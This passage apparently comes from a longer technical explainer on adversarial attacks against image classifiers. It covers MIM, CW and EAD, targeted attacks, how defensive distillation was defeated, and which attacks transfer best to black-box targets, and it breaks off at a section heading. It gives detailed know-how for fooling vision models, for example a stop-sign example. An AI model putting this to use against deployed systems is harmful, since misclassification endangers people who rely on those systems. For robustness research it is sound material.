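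The result depends on the decay factor, μ. With a decay of 0.5, the first pixel's sum after the second gradient would be 0.375 − 0.5 = −0.125, and MIM would reverse direction too. With a decay of 0, MIM is the same as BIM. A gradient from k steps ago has μᵏ times the weight of the current one, so a decay of 1 weights all gradients equally and a decay above 1 gives older gradients more weight. Dong, Liao and colleagues tried decays from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1, using images made on Inception v3. The success rate against each of the three other networks they attacked rose until the decay was near 1 and then fell.

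MIM divides each gradient by its L1 norm because the gradients' sizes vary a lot between steps. One reason they vary is that the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct class's logit is that class's probability minus 1. When a surrogate gives "stop" a probability of 84%, the derivative is −0.16. After a few steps have lowered the probability to 35%, it is −0.65, about four times as large. Without the division, the later gradients could outweigh the earlier ones. If the first gradient in the example had been (0.003, −0.001), the plain sum after the second would be (−0.997, −1.001), and the first gradient would not affect the step. The division turns (0.003, −0.001) into (0.75, −0.25), as before. Dong, Liao and colleagues say that any other norm would also work.

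FGSM moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full budget ε, unless the pixel reaches pure black or white first. An iterative attack with a step size of ε/T moves a pixel that far only if all T steps go in the same direction. With a budget of 16 and ten steps of 1.6, a pixel that moves up seven times and down three times ends 6.4 levels above its original value. Momentum makes the sign of each pixel's step change less often, so MIM perturbations usually have a larger L2 norm than BIM perturbations under the same L∞ budget, which is easy to miss when a paper reports only ε.

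MIM also works with several surrogates. Dong, Liao and colleagues average the surrogates' logits before the softmax, compute one loss from the average, and add its gradient to the running sum. They compared this with averaging the probabilities, as Liu and colleagues do, and with averaging the losses. They attacked each of four networks in turn, using the other three as surrogates, and averaging the logits gave the highest success rate on the target for FGSM, BIM and MIM. Using MIM with averaged logits, they won both the untargeted and the targeted attack contests at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference.

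### Aiming at a chosen label

To make a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct label with the chosen label y* and lowers the loss instead of raising it. For FGSM this gives

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y*))

BIM and PGD make the same two changes at each step. Targeted MIM adds up the normalised gradients for y* and subtracts α times the sign of the sum.

Untargeted and targeted attacks push the logits in different ways. For the stop-sign photograph with probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", the untargeted gradient combines the gradients of the three logits with weights of −0.16, +0.11 and +0.04. It pushes "stop" down and puts more weight on raising "yield", the most likely wrong label, than on raising "speed limit". If the attacker targets "speed limit", the weights are −0.84, −0.11 and +0.96, so the attack also pushes "yield" down.

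Kurakin and colleagues usually chose the label that the network considered least likely as the target. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only change the predicted label from one breed of sled dog to another. The least likely label is generally very different from the true one, such as "airplane" for an image of a dog. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* also uses a single-step version with a randomly chosen target label.

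Targeted attacks often run for more steps than untargeted ones. In the 2017 contest, Dong, Liao and colleagues used 10 steps for their untargeted entry and 20 or 40 for their targeted one, depending on the budget. Wang and colleagues use 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones, with a step size of 1.6/255. Without projection, 300 steps could move a pixel by 480 grey levels, thirty times their budget, so their targeted attacks rely on projection to stay within it.

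### Cost and usual settings

Most of the computation in all these attacks goes into gradients, each of which takes one forward and one backward pass through the surrogate. FGSM computes one gradient per image, BIM and MIM compute one per step, and PGD computes one per step for each random start. MIM also stores the running sum, which is the same size as the image. The targeted versions take the same amount of computation per step. With several surrogates, each step requires a forward and a backward pass through every one. The untargeted contest entry used ten steps on eight networks, so it took 80 passes in each direction per image.

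| Attack | Experiment | ε | Step size | Steps | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Goodfellow and colleagues, MNIST | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | none |
| BIM | Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 1/255 | 20 | none |
| PGD | Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 or 100 | none |
| PGD | Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 or 20 | none |
| MIM | Dong, Liao and colleagues, ImageNet | 16/255 | 1.6/255 | 10 | 1.0 |

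Each ε is defined relative to a pixel scale. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, but they had first rescaled the images so that the pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. Their 0.1 is therefore not directly comparable with 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The number of steps also has to suit the step size. In the MNIST setting, 40 steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.4, so a mid-grey pixel that starts 0.3 below its original value can end no more than 0.1 above it, even if every gradient is positive. With 100 steps, it can cross the whole interval. On CIFAR-10, seven steps of 2 grey levels cover 14 levels of the 16-level interval, while 20 steps could cover it more than twice. A weak result from a short PGD run may therefore mean only that the attack had too few steps.

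### Extensions of MIM

Most of MIM's successors keep the running sum and change the gradient that goes into it, usually by averaging over several images so that the perturbation is less specific to one surrogate at one point. NI-FGSM, the simplest change, does no averaging. It computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current image in the direction of the momentum, at xₜ + α · μ · gₜ. VMI-FGSM samples random points near the current image and adds a correction equal to their average gradient minus the gradient at the image itself. In the formula Wang and colleagues give, the image's own gradient cancels out, leaving the average over the neighbourhood. EMI-FGSM samples along the direction of the previous step's gradient. Other attacks compute gradients on transformed copies of the image. DIM, from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), randomly resizes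 and pads the image before each gradient, so the running sum combines gradients from many versions of it. SIM averages the gradients of several scaled copies at every step. TIM aims for a perturbation that works on shifted copies, but saves computation by blurring a single gradient with a Gaussian filter, which approximates the average over small shifts. Explicit averaging takes much more computation, since ten steps with 20 samples each require 200 gradients instead of 10.

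## How do CW and EAD compute a perturbation?

CW and EAD look for the smallest perturbation that makes the surrogate misclassify the image. An image close to a class boundary therefore gets a smaller perturbation than one far from it. FGSM, PGD and MIM instead raise the surrogate's loss as far as they can within a fixed perturbation budget, which is the same for every image.

Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in this form in 2013, using the L2 norm and the cross-entropy loss. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) kept the form but changed the loss, the optimiser and the way of keeping pixels valid. They built three attacks, one each for the L2 norm, the L∞ norm and the number of changed pixels. "CW" usually means the L2 attack, which EAD extends.

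### The CW objective

The attacker minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′)

over all images x′ whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The first term is the squared L2 norm of the perturbation. The constant c sets how much the second term counts, and for a targeted attack with the chosen label t that term is

f(x′) = max( max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ t} − Z_t(x′), −κ )

where Zᵢ is the surrogate's logit for class i. The inner difference is the lead of the strongest other class over the chosen one. With the confidence parameter κ at 0, f is positive as long as another class leads, and it stays at 0 once the chosen class has caught up. From then on only the distance term has a gradient, and it pulls the image back towards the original. The two terms balance close to the boundary.

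Carlini and Wagner treat only targeted attacks. They regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong label and keeping the closest result. The untargeted loss reverses the comparison, with y as the correct label:

f(x′) = max( Z_y(x′) − max{Zᵢ(x′) : i ≠ y}, −κ )

For the stop-sign photograph with logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", the untargeted loss is 4 − 2 = 2. If the attacker targets "speed limit", the loss is 4 − 1 = 3. If a perturbation changes the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, the untargeted loss falls to 0 and the untargeted attack has succeeded, but the targeted loss only falls to 3 − 1 = 2.

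### Finding the right c

Suppose one pixel decides between two labels. The correct label leads by 2, and each increase of 0.1 in the pixel reduces the lead by 1, so the boundary is at an increase of 0.2. The attacker chooses the increase δ that minimises δ² + c · max(2 − 10δ, 0), where c is the weight on the second term. Below the boundary, increasing δ raises the first term at a rate of 2δ and lowers the second at a rate of 10c. These rates are equal at δ = 5c, so the minimum is there or at the boundary, whichever is smaller. With c = 0.02, the pixel increases by 0.1, which is halfway to the boundary. It reaches the boundary only if c is at least 0.04.

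A larger c does no harm in this example, but it does when the input has thousands of pixels. The first steps then follow the direction that reduces f fastest, with almost no influence from the distance, and the optimiser may settle on a needlessly large perturbation. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1 and always succeeded with c above 1, but with larger perturbations. They therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. If 0.01 fails and 1 succeeds, the attacker tries a value in between, keeps the part of the range where failure turns into success, and repeats. Each value requires a new optimisation run. In 70% of cases, the smallest working c gave a distance within 5% of the best they could find, and in 98% it was within 30%.

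### Keeping pixels valid

An optimiser that adjusts pixels freely will sometimes push them below 0 or above 1. Clipping them after each step, as BIM does, interferes with optimisers that carry information over from earlier steps. Clipping inside the loss instead turns 1.29 and 1.3 both into 1, so the gradient for a pixel in that range is zero and the optimiser can't bring it back.

Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems by optimising a new variable w for each pixel and computing the pixel from it:

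x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so ½(tanh(w) + 1) is a valid pixel value for every w. A w of 0 gives 0.5, a w of 1 gives about 0.88 and a w of 3 gives about 0.998. In practice the factor is slightly above ½, because a pure white pixel would otherwise need an infinite w.

CW minimises the objective with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each variable to the recent size of its gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good images but took much longer. Like PGD, CW can start from several random points near the original image, in case one run ends in a poor local minimum.

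### Why the loss uses logits

Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on MNIST, using randomly chosen target labels. With the tanh substitution, the logit margin succeeded on every image. The same margin computed from the softmax probabilities succeeded on only 44%. Cross-entropy also succeeded on every image, but its perturbations were about a quarter larger than those from the logit margin.

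The softmax function explains the gap between logits and probabilities. If the logits are 20, 5 and 3, the second class has a probability of about 0.0000003. Raising its logit by 1 reduces the logit margin from 15 to 14, but raises the probability only to about 0.0000008. A loss based on the probability therefore hardly changes near the original image but changes very quickly near the boundary, so no single c suits the whole path. For one such loss, the c found by the search averaged about a million. Logits change much more evenly. On straight lines from original images to adversarial ones, the target label's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

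### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed as a general defence, appeared robust because of this weakness of probabilities. The owner first trains a network whose logits are divided by a temperature T, often 100, before the softmax. The owner then uses that network's probabilities for the training images as soft labels to train a second network with the same architecture and temperature. For ordinary use, the owner sets the temperature back to 1.

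During training, the second network has to produce logits about T times larger to make up for the division. Carlini and Wagner measured the average L1 norm of the logits at 5.8 for an undefended network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. If the stop-sign logits grow from 4, 2 and 1 to 400, 200 and 100, the probability of "yield" is about 10⁻⁸⁷. That is too small for a 32-bit number, so it rounds to 0, and the probability of "stop" rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the untargeted cross-entropy loss with respect to the "stop" logit is the probability of "stop" minus 1, which is now exactly 0, so FGSM and PGD have no gradient to use. A targeted cross-entropy loss still has a gradient mathematically, but not in software that computes the probability before taking its logarithm. The logit margin is 200, and its gradient is as usable as before.

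Distillation had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. CW succeeded on every image, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the distillation temperature had no visible effect on the distance it needed. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost nothing. That seems a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the average L2 distance for a random target label rose by about 80%, from 0.33 on the undefended network to 0.60 on the distilled one. On MNIST it rose by only about 25%, from 1.76 to 2.2.

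The earlier attacks failed mostly for numerical reasons. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified an existing attack by shrinking the inputs to the softmax and making two other small changes. The modified attack produced the chosen label for 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. FGSM is an exception, since it still failed on distilled networks when the softmax inputs were divided by T, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) mentions a later version of distillation in which Papernot and colleagues addressed numerical instabilities.

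A transfer attacker already avoids the target's vanishing gradients by using a surrogate. The main benefit of a logit loss for this attacker is that κ directly sets the margin by which the surrogate must misclassify the input.

### EAD adds an L1 penalty

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, keep the CW loss f and add the L1 norm of the perturbation to the objective:

minimise c · f(x′) + β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²

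The combination of the two norms is called the elastic net, which statisticians use to select a few relevant variables from many. When β = 0, the L1 term disappears and the formula becomes the CW L2 objective.

The L1 penalty is larger than the squared L2 penalty only for small changes. With β = 0.01, changing a pixel by 0.001 adds 0.000001 to the squared L2 term and 0.00001, ten times as much, to the L1 term. For a change of 0.1, the L1 term is only a tenth of the squared L2 term. Under CW, tiny changes to thousands of pixels add almost nothing to the penalty. Under EAD, each of them has to reduce f noticeably to offset its L1 penalty, so the attacker does better to leave most pixels alone and change the rest more.

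The L1 norm has no gradient at zero, and ordinary optimisers rarely land exactly there. Chen and colleagues first tried the tanh substitution with Adam and found that β made hardly any difference. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 reduced the average L1 norm only from 22.46 to 22.27. With the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), the same increase reduced it from 22.63 to 13.56.

ISTA leaves the L1 norm out of the gradient and deals with it separately. Each iteration starts with an ordinary gradient step on the other two terms, c · f and the squared L2 norm. The algorithm then compares each proposed pixel value with the original:

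- If the pixel has risen by more than β, subtract β, and cap the result at 1.
- If it has fallen by more than β, add β, and raise the result to 0 if it is negative.
- If it has changed by β or less, restore the original value.

With β = 0.01, proposed changes of 0.03, 0.004 and −0.02 become 0.02, 0 and −0.01. The second pixel returns to its original value, but it moves again if the proposed change in a later gradient step is more than 0.01.

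The threshold in this procedure is β, whereas textbook ISTA uses β multiplied by the step size. Chen and colleagues start with a step size of 0.01, so their algorithm in effect penalises the L1 norm a hundred times more strongly than the formula does, and the difference grows as the step size falls. An implementation based on the formula alone should therefore produce less sparse perturbations at the same β.

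Their experiments use a faster variant, FISTA, which takes each gradient step from a point slightly ahead of the current image. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k iterations, that point is

y⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ + k/(k+3) · (x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁾)

The factor k/(k+3) is 0 at first, 0.25 after one iteration and close to 1 after a few hundred, so the algorithm gradually builds up momentum.

### Two rules for the final image

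An EAD run produces many images that fool the surrogate, and the last is not necessarily the best, so Chen and colleagues choose among all of them. The elastic-net rule picks the image with the smallest β‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂², and the L1 rule picks the one with the smallest ‖x′ − x‖₁.

The elastic-net and L1 rules can pick different images. For example, suppose β = 0.01 and there are two successful images, one with four pixels changed by 0.1 each and another with a single pixel changed by 0.3. The first has an L1 norm of 0.4 and an elastic-net score of 0.004 + 0.04 = 0.044. The second has an L1 norm of 0.3 and a score of 0.003 + 0.09 = 0.093. The elastic-net rule picks the first image and the L1 rule picks the second.

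The table shows the average perturbation sizes Chen and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 for targeted white-box attacks with random target labels. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the last column converts the largest change to grey levels. All four attacks succeeded on every image. For BIM, the researchers searched for the smallest budget that worked on each image.

| Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ | L∞ in grey levels |
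|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 33.3 | 0.68 | 0.018 | 4.6 |
| CW | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 | 11.2 |
| EAD, elastic-net rule | 8.18 | 0.502 | 0.097 | 24.7 |
| EAD, L1 rule | 6.066 | 0.613 | 0.17 | 43.4 |

Each attack does best in the norm it minimises, but raising β lowers the L1 norm only up to a point. With the L1 rule, the average L1 norm on CIFAR-10 fell to 5.15 at β = 0.005 but rose to 6.57 at β = 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to excessive shrinking.

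### The confidence parameter κ

With κ = 0, CW and EAD halt as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the image, which makes the image less likely to fool a different model. Suppose the surrogate gives such an image logits of 3.00 for "stop" and 3.01 for "yield". The target, whose boundary is slightly different, gives it 3.4 and 2.6 and still classifies it as "stop".

With κ set to 5, the attacker continues until the surrogate's logit for the wrong label is 5 higher than its logit for the correct one. The surrogate's logits for the correct and wrong labels might then be 1 and 6, and the target's 1.9 and 5.1. The target's margin is smaller, but the target now also classifies the image as "yield". Carlini and Wagner found that images transferred more often as κ increased.

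The margin requires a larger perturbation. In the earlier one-pixel example, the correct label starts with a lead of 2, and with κ = 5 the attack must turn that lead into a deficit of 5. The pixel must change by 0.7 instead of 0.2, which makes the squared distance about twelve times as large, and c must be at least 0.14. If κ is too large, the optimiser may find no suitable image, and Chen and colleagues report that transfer can then get worse.

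What a given κ requires depends on the surrogate and on the formula used for the loss. Doubling all of a network's logits would leave every label unchanged, but a κ of 5 would then require a margin of only 2.5 on the original scale. In their paper on the Buffer Zones defence, Mahmood and colleagues write the CW loss with confidence scores between 0 and 1 in place of logits. The margin between two such scores can't exceed 1, so an attacker who followed that formula could never reach a κ of 5.

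### Rounding to 8 bits

CW and EAD treat pixels as continuous values, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255, so an attacker who uploads a file has to round the pixel values. A change of 0.0015 on a 0-to-1 scale is about 0.4 of a grey level, and if the original pixel was a whole number, rounding removes the change.

FGSM seldom has this problem because a budget of 0.1 moves each pixel by about 25 levels, so half a level more or less rarely matters. CW perturbations can be far smaller. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 distance of 0.96 for random target labels. Spread over the 268,203 values of a 299-by-299 colour image, that is a root-mean-square change of about half a grey level.

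Carlini and Wagner round every image to integer pixel values and count only attacks that still succeed afterwards. When rounding undoes the misclassification, they restore it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time, which never failed in their experiments. In a transfer attack the search runs on the surrogate, so it restores the surrogate's misclassification but not necessarily the target's. A positive κ should make the search less necessary, because the surrogate then misclassifies the image by a margin that rounding is less likely to erase.

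### Cost and usual settings

CW and EAD need far more gradient computations per image than ten-step MIM, because the attacker runs a long optimisation for every value of c. The table gives settings from two papers, all for κ = 0.

| Attack | Experiment | Values of c | Iterations per value | Optimiser | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW | Carlini and Wagner, comparison of losses | 20 | 10,000 | Adam | none |
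| CW | Chen and colleagues | 9 | 1,000 | Adam | none |
| EAD | Chen and colleagues | 9 | 1,000 | FISTA | 0.001 |

The settings in the first row require 200,000 gradients per image, and those in the other two rows require 9,000 each. Adam came within 95% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases, so the longer runs were mostly a precaution. Chen and colleagues start the search at c = 0.001. They chose β = 0.001 because it greatly reduced the L1 norm on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and, in their judgement, did not make the other two norms much worse. The table of sizes supports this only in part, since the largest change on CIFAR-10 more than doubled.

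Carlini and Wagner report that none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per image, and that their L2 attack can process hundreds of images at once on a GPU. They report that iterative FGSM is about ten times faster. A transfer attacker can also influence the running time through the size of the surrogate. The small surrogate that Mahmood and colleagues use against the nine defences has the same layers as Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 classifier.

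### Comparing CW and EAD with PGD

PGD requires an L∞ budget, commonly 8/255 (8 grey levels) on CIFAR-10, but CW and EAD do not. In the table of sizes, the largest change for random target labels averages 11 grey levels for CW and much more for EAD, so both exceed that budget. For the easiest wrong label, which is closer to an untargeted attack, the average is about 6 levels for CW, 12 for EAD with the elastic-net rule and 26 for EAD with the L1 rule.

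If an experimenter discards every image above the limit, EAD will have a low success rate even if those images would have fooled the target. Clipping the images to the limit is no better, because the clipped images no longer solve EAD's optimisation problem. If EAD has changed one pixel by 43 levels, for example, clipping removes four fifths of that change. In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) objected that a public contest's limit of 0.3 per pixel discouraged attacks designed for other norms.

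Dropping the L∞ limit for CW and EAD alone would be unfair to PGD in that norm, but a fixed L∞ budget already favours PGD in L2. If PGD moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the L2 norm of the perturbation is 1.74, more than four times the CW average of 0.392. PGD also keeps raising the loss after the surrogate misclassifies the image, while it has steps and budget left, whereas CW with κ = 0 moves back towards the original image once it crosses the boundary. If PGD images transfer better, it may simply be because they are further past the boundary.

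Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack would be a closer match. Minimising the L∞ norm directly works badly because the norm penalises only the largest change, so the optimiser ends up swapping one large change for another. Their attack instead penalises every change by the amount it exceeds a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% each time all the changes fit under it. On CIFAR-10 with random target labels, it needed a largest change of 0.013 on average, compared with 0.014 for the iterative version of FGSM. However, Mahmood and colleagues give the L2 formula for CW. In their study of nine defences, they count an attack as successful only if the perturbation also stays below a set distance in a chosen norm, so the results for CW and EAD depend on that norm and on κ as well as on the defence.

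## Which of the five attacks transfers best, and why?

A perturbation transfers when the pixel changes that raise the surrogate's loss also raise the target's. For small perturbations, the two models' gradients determine how far this happens. Write g for the surrogate's gradient and h for the target's, both computed at the original image. FGSM on the surrogate changes pixel i by ε · sign(gᵢ), so to first order

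rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · (h₁ sign(g₁) + h₂ sign(g₂) + … + hₙ sign(gₙ))

When FGSM uses a surrogate's gradient g to attack a target with gradient h, the target's loss rises, to first order, by ε times the inner product of h with the signs of g. If the signs of g and h all agree, the rise is ε times the L1 norm of h, the same as in a white-box attack. For example, suppose g is (0.5, −0.2, 0.01), h is (0.3, 0.1, −0.02) and ε is 8/255. The signs agree only on the first pixel, and the target's loss rises by 8/255 × (0.3 − 0.1 − 0.02), or about 0.006, compared with 0.013 in a white-box attack.

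A transferred perturbation can succeed even if its signs only roughly match those of h. If all the entries of h had the same size and 55% of the signs matched, the transferred perturbation would raise the loss by a tenth as much as the white-box one (55% minus 45%). In an example from Goodfellow and colleagues, a white-box step of one grey level changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph. If the loss were linear, an attacker with a budget of 16 levels could change that label with a perturbation only a sixteenth as effective per level.

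### Gradient alignment and the choice of surrogate

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives the same estimate for several norms. Under an L2 limit, the rise is ε‖h‖₂ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is the share of the white-box rise that the transferred perturbation achieves (0.76 in the example above). ‖h‖₂ depends only on the target, so a classifier with large input gradients is easier to fool from any surrogate.

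The experiment used MNIST images of 8s and 9s. The target was trained on 5,900 digits and the surrogate on 5,900 others, and the attacker sent no queries. The models were support vector machines, logistic and ridge classifiers, small neural networks and random forests, each in a strongly and a weakly regularised version. Regularisation penalises complicated solutions during training, so the model learns a smoother function. The cosine similarity between two models' gradients correlated with how similar their perturbations were. It also correlated with the ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under a white-box attack.

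Attacks crafted on strongly regularised surrogates transferred better than those crafted on weakly regularised ones. This held for all five types of surrogate that have gradients, with p-values below 0.01 over ten repetitions. It also seemed to hold when the surrogates had only a fifth of the training data. Demontis and colleagues explain that a weakly regularised model's loss has many small peaks, whose positions change when the training data change. An attack that climbs one of these peaks may have found one that exists only in the surrogate. However, the smoother, strongly regularised surrogates need larger perturbations before they misclassify an image themselves.

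It's unclear how far the advice to choose a simple surrogate extends. The neural networks in these experiments had two hidden layers of 50 units, and the comparisons hold only within one type of model, so they don't show that a shallow ImageNet network is a better surrogate than a deep one. An attacker also can't measure the cosine in practice, because it requires the target's gradient.

Random forests have no gradient, yet they misclassified many of the transferred digits even at small budgets. One tree labelled a digit "8" if a certain pixel was above 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes nearly every pixel a little, so it probably flips some decision on every path through a tree. The forests held up much better in Android malware detection, where the attack had an L1 limit and changed only a few features.

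### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

The gradient estimate concerns a single direction. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) studied how many perpendicular directions would fool a model. They proved that the largest possible number of perpendicular directions that each achieve at least a fraction α of the maximum first-order rise in loss is 1/α², rounded down, or the number of pixels if that is smaller. If a fifth of the maximum rise is enough to change the label, there are 25 such directions. The more of these directions two models have, the more likely they are to share some.

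On two fully connected MNIST networks, with an L2 limit of 5, an average of 44 perpendicular directions per image fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the directions fooled the surrogate in 99% of cases and the target in 89%. On two convolutional networks, about 15 directions fooled the surrogate and only about two of these also fooled the target, but random mixtures still fooled the target in 63% of cases.

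Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the models' class boundaries are. They moved from a test digit toward an adversarial image until each model changed its label. An undefended neural network changed its label after an average L2 distance of 1.64, and the boundary of a second such network was on average 0.32 nearer or farther, so an attacker who goes a little past the surrogate's boundary will usually cross the target's as well. With an adversarially trained target, the gap grew to 0.63, still small compared with the budget of 5. The boundaries were also close in random directions and in the direction of digits from other classes, so the models resemble each other in general, not just where they are vulnerable.

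*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) attributes the resemblance to non-robust features, which are patterns in images that predict the label well but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. Networks trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that adds the pattern of a wrong class can fool many of them. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered training images until a network assigned them a chosen wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The new network classified ordinary images far better than chance, though not as well as a normally trained one, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

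Adversarial images do not always transfer. Tramèr and colleagues built a variant of MNIST on which they did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although both models were accurate and vulnerable to direct attack. This suggests that models that separate the classes differently share fewer adversarial images, which may be why these images transfer less often between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

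### FGSM, BIM and MIM under one budget

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues allows a direct comparison of three gradient attacks. They altered 1,000 images from an ImageNet-compatible dataset, resized to 224 by 224 pixels, using ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and an L∞ budget of 16/255. BIM and MIM took ten steps of 1.6/255. The table shows the attack success rates on the surrogate and on seven undefended targets. The last four targets are vision transformers. MEF and OPS are the best of the later attacks in two of the benchmark's categories. (The benchmark also includes defended targets.)

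| Network | FGSM | BIM | MIM | MEF | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% | 95.3% | 98.8% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 53.4% | 94.1% | 98.6% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% | 91.4% | 98.7% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.5% | 68.4% | 90.6% |
| PiT | 14.1% | 11.7% | 22.5% | 80.8% | 95.3% |
| Visformer | 18.7% | 14.4% | 26.2% | 88.7% | 97.1% |
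| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% | 28.1% | 88.3% | 96.3% |

BIM fools the surrogate twice as often as FGSM does, but it fools every other network less often. Wang and colleagues call this overfitting to the surrogate, because it resembles a classifier that memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. BIM's first step has the same signs as FGSM's. Each later step follows the surrogate's gradient at the altered image, so it responds to small bends in the surrogate's loss that the target's loss doesn't share. If the surrogate's loss starts to fall as a pixel gets brighter, BIM darkens the pixel again, even if the target's loss is still rising.

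Momentum makes MIM reverse fewer of its pixel changes. MIM keeps the high success rate on the surrogate and has the highest success rate of the three on every target.

Perturbation size may explain some of the differences, since BIM perturbations tend to be smaller than MIM perturbations under the same budget. But the direction of the perturbation must matter too, because FGSM moves almost every pixel by the full 16 levels and still transfers less well than MIM to all seven targets.

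FGSM fooled VGG-16 slightly more often than it fooled the surrogate, possibly because VGG-16 is easier to fool in general. The success rate also counts any wrong label, so it includes images that the target would misclassify without an attack. This matters most for the lowest rates, such as BIM's 7.5% on ViT.

### How far the later methods go

With the same surrogate, budget and number of steps, MIM's average success rate on the seven targets is 34%, compared with 87% for MEF and 96% for OPS. MEF looks for a flat maximum, an altered image whose neighbours also have a high loss on the surrogate. Such an image is likely to have a high loss on the target even if the target's loss surface is slightly shifted, while an image on a narrow peak may not. OPS computes gradients on randomly perturbed and transformed versions of the image, which makes it harder for the attack to overfit to the surrogate.

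OPS nearly closes the gap between network types. ViT misclassifies 90.6% of the OPS images, compared with 14.5% of the MIM images. Weak transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer was thus largely a limitation of the older attacks. However, methods that sample around the image compute many gradients per step, so they require more computation for the same number of steps.

Newer attacks don't always transfer better. VMI-FGSM, an early extension of MIM that averages gradients over a neighbourhood, fools VGG-16 in 70.8% of cases and ViT in 31.9%. Wang and colleagues point out that several later gradient attacks do worse, and they blame papers that compared new methods only with weak baselines. One of these later attacks, AI-FGTM, does worse than plain MIM on all seven undefended targets.

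### CW and EAD as κ rises

The transfer of CW and EAD images depends mainly on the confidence parameter κ, which sets how far past the surrogate's decision boundary an image must be. Chen and colleagues made targeted MNIST images on an undefended network and tested them on a network defensively distilled at a temperature of 100. The table shows the results for random target labels, with EAD using the elastic-net rule. The L2 norms are averages over the images that fooled the distilled network.

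| κ | CW success | CW L2 | EAD success | EAD L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.03 | 0.6% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 6.5% | 2.00 | 8.4% | 1.99 |
| 20 | 44.4% | 3.32 | 37.0% | 2.99 |
| 30 | 78.1% | 4.15 | 76.3% | 3.91 |
| 40 | 87.4% | 4.98 | 95.2% | 4.81 |
| 50 | 80.6% | 5.64 | 98.6% | 5.76 |
| 60 | 67.9% | 6.40 | 90.0% | 6.42 |

With κ = 0, almost nothing transfers. As κ rises, the images move far enough past the surrogate's boundary to cross the target's too, as we would expect from Tramèr and colleagues' measurements. At high κ, transfer rates fall because the optimiser fails more often to find an image with the required margin.

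At κ = 20 and κ = 30, CW succeeds slightly more often than EAD, but its perturbations are larger. At a similar L2 norm, EAD succeeds more often. CW at κ = 25 fools the target in 62.9% of cases with an average L2 norm of 3.84, while EAD at κ = 30 fools it in 76.3% with an average of 3.91. However, EAD makes larger changes to individual pixels, with an average L∞ norm of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for CW.

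Chen and colleagues credit EAD's advantage to its shrinkage step. The small changes that this step discards might help only against the surrogate, but the experiment doesn't test this.

They also ran BIM, which fooled the distilled network in less than 2% of cases. This is weak evidence about how well BIM transfers, because they gave each image the smallest budget that fooled the surrogate. BIM therefore stopped near the surrogate's decision boundary, as CW does with κ = 0, and transferred about as badly. A fair comparison with CW at κ = 40 would have given BIM a larger budget.

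### EAD against Mądry's digit classifier

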